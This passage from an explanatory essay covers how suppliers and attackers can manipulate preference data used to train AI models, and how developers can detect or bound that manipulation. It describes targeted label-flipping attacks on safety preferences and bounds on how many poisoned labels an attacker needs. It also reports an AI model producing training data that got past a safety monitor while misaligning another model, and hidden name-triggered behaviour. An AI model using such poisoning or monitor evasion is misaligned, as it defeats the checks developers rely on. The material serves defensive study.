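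In the earlier example, A won 400 of 1,000 comparisons with B, and the supplier withheld 450 of the 600 losses to raise A's observed win rate to 73%. With a complete log of assignments, the developer would see that 450 were unanswered. A's true win rate would be 40% if all of them were losses and 85% if all were wins. This range requires no assumption about why the answers are missing, and its width equals the share of assignments without an answer. If only 5% are unanswered, withholding answers can shift the observed win rate by at most five percentage points.

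The supplier can still get A to 73% by reporting 327 of the 600 losses as wins, which leaves no gap in the log. Random assignment and logging therefore push a determined supplier away from selecting evidence and towards falsifying labels. This helps the developer, because an auditor is more likely to expose false labels than to notice missing records.

Random assignment also stops an attacker from choosing a subject that nobody else votes on, as in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues. It doesn't help if a vendor recruits only annotators who share its view. The developer would have to sample the annotators too, or give the same pairs to several vendors.

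Chatbot users write their own prompts and rarely vote on the answers. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report that users of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 reacted to about 4.5% of its messages between August and November 2022. Users might have approved of all the other messages or none of them, so the possible range for the overall share they would have approved of is more than 95 percentage points wide. A developer could ask a random sample of users to rate a random sample of answers and compare those ratings with the voluntary votes.

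### Hidden checks and how they leak

A developer can look for false labels by mixing in comparisons whose answers it already trusts. A vendor that learns to recognise these comparisons can label them honestly and the rest as it likes, so the developer has to decide how many to use at a time.

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses this problem for benchmarks, the tests that rank AI models. In their model, an evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a company trains its model to score well. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the company gains nothing by improving on any others. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a hidden set, the company does best by improving on every task it thinks might come up. The result is ideal for society if the company's beliefs about how likely each task is to come up match how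 much each task matters.

A score based on one task is very noisy. Averaging over k tasks divides the variance of the score by about k, but it also reveals k tasks per round. Truong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting harm, which after t rounds is proportional to

kt / (kt + N)

where N is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and four per round, this limit reaches half its maximum after 100 rounds. With 32 per round, it gets there after about 13 rounds, although the standard deviation of the score is almost two-thirds lower.

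The evaluator can offset the leak by continually shifting the test towards neglected tasks, using incident reports and coverage reviews. In a simulation based on 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the harm kept growing without these corrections but rose and then fell with them. Truong and colleagues also derive a rule for choosing k that weighs noise against leakage. If scores across the 400 tasks have a standard deviation of 0.5, the rule gives three or four tasks per round when the evaluator shifts a tenth of the test's weight each round, and about five when it shifts a fifth.

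For preference data, this suggests using a few hidden comparisons in each delivery and replacing them often. The theory depends on vendors' beliefs about what the developer might check, and the developer can't easily measure those beliefs. Private checks are also harder for outsiders to audit. On questions of taste, the developer has no correct answers to check against.

### When the selection is only partly known

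Many existing datasets lack a complete log, but the developer may still know something about how the supplier selected the records. For example, a contract might limit how many records the supplier may discard. Suppose the developer knows that the supplier submitted every win for A and submitted each loss with a probability of at least 0.25. By the selection formula, an observed win rate of 0.73 implies a true rate of 0.73 if the supplier withheld nothing, and 0.40 if the supplier submitted only a quarter of the losses. The true rate could be anywhere between these values, so the developer can't tell which response most people prefer.

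More records from the same supplier barely help. With 550 records, sampling error widens the range to about 0.36 to 0.76. With a hundred times as many, it narrows to almost exactly 0.40 to 0.73, but adding more records can't narrow it any further. By contrast, if the developer assigned 200 comparisons at random and A won 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.33 to 0.47. That would be enough to conclude that most people prefer B, provided the annotators answered honestly.

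If the developer knows only that the supplier submitted at least 25% of A's losses, it can conclude that most people prefer A only if A's observed win rate is above 80%, and that most prefer B only if that rate is below 50%. To conclude from an observed rate of 73% that most people prefer A, the developer would have to know that the supplier submitted more than 37.5% of the losses. If the developer doesn't know which response the supplier favours, and the supplier may have withheld up to three-quarters of either the wins or the losses, the true rate behind an observed 73% could be anywhere from 40% to 91%.

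A developer who picks the middle of the range is guessing how much the supplier withheld. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.5, optimisation could multiply the odds of A by anything from 0.44 to 7.1, depending on that guess. It would be safer to leave the odds unchanged and pay for random comparisons of the pairs that matter most.

### Checking the procedure

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found that checking the quality of explanations for automated decisions is a poor way for an auditor to detect whether they were selectively chosen. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. In one of their examples, a lender could truthfully tell a rejected woman that she needed a higher income and two more years of work, or that she would have got the loan if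 she were a man. A lender who wants to hide discrimination will give her the first explanation.

Hinns and colleagues used DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactual explanations partly at random. To imitate selection, they barred it from changing sensitive features such as sex and marital status. In 25 of 100 matched runs, the selected explanations changed fewer features on average than the unselected ones, although an auditor might expect them to be worse, for example by changing more features than necessary. Changing the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, often affected the quality scores more than selection did.

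Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether the provider followed a declared procedure. The provider would have to disclose its code, random seeds, computing budget and rule for ranking explanations, including how it breaks ties. In one test, the provider claimed to show the explanation closest to each person's real data, and an auditor who reran the program found that this was false. In another, the provider claimed to prefer explanations that changed the fewest features, a rule that often produced ties. The first ten cases were consistent with this claim, and only eight of the first 100 contradicted it. If 8% of cases contradict the claim, a random sample of ten will include none of them 43% of the time, and a sample of 50 will include none less than 2% of the time.

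For preference data, the declared procedure would specify how the developer or vendor draws pairs, who judges them and which records a filter removes. An auditor could use the log to rerun the draw and the filter. A match would show that the dataset is consistent with the procedure, but the vendor could still have run several procedures in private and declared only the one with the best results, much like the sender in Arieli and Stewart's model.

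Declaring the procedure before collecting any data makes this harder, but a vendor can still declare a biased procedure and follow it faithfully, as the prosecutor did in the courtroom example.

### Whether raters notice altered choices

An auditor could also show annotators their recorded choices and ask them to confirm or explain each one. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would notice if someone had changed the record. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, Wu used the next page to present the response they had rejected as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice.

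Participants failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

Participants didn't see the two responses side by side again and had no reason to expect a trick, so annotators might catch more altered labels if auditors openly asked about errors. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, some only in a questionnaire afterwards. Even so, a vendor that altered labels could expect few annotators to object.

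Wu also tested 15 language models as judges, calmly telling each one that it had preferred the response it had actually rejected. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The models could see their earlier answers, including their reasoning. When the earlier answer was only a label, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still noticed nearly every error. Social pressure was far more effective. When the experimenter named the model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better, the median acceptance rate across 13 models was 91.4%.

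A log that records each choice as the annotator makes it is better evidence than a later confirmation of that choice. The developer can check for false labels by showing both responses to new judges, but people often disagree even with honest labels. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and the dataset's creators had agreed with their own annotators 63% of the time.

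Suppose new judges agree with 63% of honest labels, and therefore with 37% of flipped ones. If a vendor flipped a third of its labels, overall agreement would fall to about 54%. An audit of 500 pairs would probably detect this drop if the developer knew the normal rate for similar pairs, but it couldn't identify which labels the vendor had flipped.

### Learning from labels that may be false

Some learning methods try to allow for false labels without finding them. The simplest assume that each label flips at random with a known probability ε. If the observed win rate is s, then

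true win rate = (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the late-assignment example, flipping one label in ten at random lowered the apology's support from 75% to 70%. The formula gives (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80, which is the original 75%.

The same correction amplifies the effect of strategic manipulation. If someone instead falsifies ten of the 100 labels in the apology's favour, its observed support rises to 85%, and the formula raises the estimate to 94%. Wu makes a similar criticism of noise-correction methods, which assume that an algorithm can identify and undo the pattern of errors.

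Corruption-robust learning makes the weaker assumption that an adversary may have changed any of the comparisons, up to a share ε of the total. Its conclusions must hold whichever comparisons the adversary changed. For a single pair, the true win rate must be within ε of the observed rate. If the observed rate is 85% and ε is 10%, the true rate is between 75% and 95%, so most people prefer the apology. If the observed rate were 55%, the true rate could be above or below 50%, so the result would be inconclusive.

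This bound is less useful if it applies only to the whole dataset. One per cent of 100,000 comparisons is 1,000, enough to reverse every label on a subject that has 1,000 comparisons.

Theoretical studies calculate how many false labels an attacker would need to control a model's entire policy. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds false comparisons to an honest dataset, knows everything about the learner and can write responses to suit the attack. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the study shows that the number of comparisons the attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

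Yang and colleagues study an attacker who can only flip existing labels, for a simple class of policies trained with direct preference optimisation. Training stops at the policy where the gradient, the combined push from all the comparisons and the penalty for drift, is zero. To make training stop at a different policy, the attacker has to cancel the gradient there. Each flip changes the gradient by a fixed amount of at most 2β, so

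number of flips ≥ G / (2β)

where G is the size of the gradient at the attacker's target. If G is 50 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 250 flips, and a developer can certify that no smaller attack will produce exactly that policy. Deleting a record pushes training in the same direction as flipping it, but less strongly. The bound therefore also covers a supplier who withholds records, although Yang and colleagues apply it only to flips.

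The attack may also be impossible if the dataset contains no comparisons that can push the policy toward the attacker's target. However, the guarantee concerns one complete target policy, and an attacker who wants to change a single behaviour may need far fewer flips. Flips also don't generally have a fixed effect in neural networks.

In experiments, which labels are false matters as much as how many. Wu randomly flipped labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained two small reward models on it. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were flipped for one model and 33% for the other. Accuracy is a poor way to detect false labels, since flipping 10% of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Smaller reward gaps aren't necessarily a serious problem, because random flips can shrink them without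 changing which response scores higher.

Targeted flips did more damage. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels where the two responses were closest in reward, the smaller model's preference changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu flipped the clearest 30%. Statistical tests could detect even 10% random corruption, but they required several trained models or a reference known to be clean.

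In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) show how an attacker could target a single quality, such as safety. They broke down a reward model's internal activity into interpretable features and used the safety-related ones to rank about 102,000 comparisons. Flipping a small number of the labels that most strongly favoured safe responses substantially lowered the model's safety score but had little effect on its score for ordinary chat. The ranking also helped with defence, because removing the lowest-ranked comparisons improved the safety score. A developer who relies on a limit on false labels therefore needs that limit to hold within each important subject.

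### Filtering people and records

Developers can filter out users who behave unusually, but they have to decide what counts as unusual. Xu and colleagues classed a BlenderBot conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they described as relatively arbitrary. About 30% of participants had adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages.

Feedback from adversarial users was still somewhat informative. In adversarial conversations, independent raters approved of 80.9% of the chatbot messages that users had liked, compared with 76.6% of those that got no reaction. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. Removing the adversarial group would therefore discard some useful votes. It would also miss a polite user with a political aim.

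A filter that removes people who disagree with the majority also selects evidence. If 60% of people prefer A and the filter removes half of the judgements for B, A's observed support rises to 75%.

Another approach compares each record with a few that experts have checked. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on images that attackers had subtly altered without changing their labels. The method uses verified examples of both clean and poisoned images, and flags images that resemble the poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks aimed at a single target image, while discarding less than 2% of the training data.

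Han and colleagues also cite evidence against two simpler defences. Professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisoned images of this kind, and defences that relied on a supposedly clean reference set failed when less than 1% of it was poisoned. Developers should therefore collect their trusted comparisons especially carefully. Nobody has shown that the method works on preference data. It also has no obvious way to detect selection, because a supplier who only withholds records leaves no altered records to find.

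Training data can pass a safety screen for harmful content and still teach a model harmful behaviour. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues asked a Claude model for training data that could get past a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses and still misalign a small research model. Claude could practise against the monitor and eventually succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play. An outside attacker might not get as many attempts, and the monitor is only one of several defences.

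In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that testing suspicious data separately can also give false reassurance. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. But a model trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael.

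Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model first associates German with the task of listing numbers, so the habit doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists rule out the task as the explanation for the German, which leaves the name. They found a similar effect with misaligned behaviour. These experiments trained models on example responses instead of comparisons, but they suggest that developers should check each batch and also test a model trained on the full mixture.

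### Which control points the defences protect

In the table, "partly" means that a defence works only against some kinds of manipulation or only under the assumptions described above. None of these defences helps evaluators see more of what they are judging.

| Defence | Prompts | Candidates | Evaluator's information | Labels | Submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
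| Complete log | No | No | No | Partly | Yes, except for refusals |
| Hidden checks | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Bounds under partly known selection | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Rerunning a declared procedure | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| New judgements of sampled pairs | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Corruption-robust learning | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Filters on unusual users | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
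| Cleaning from verified examples (tested on images) | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Safety screening | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
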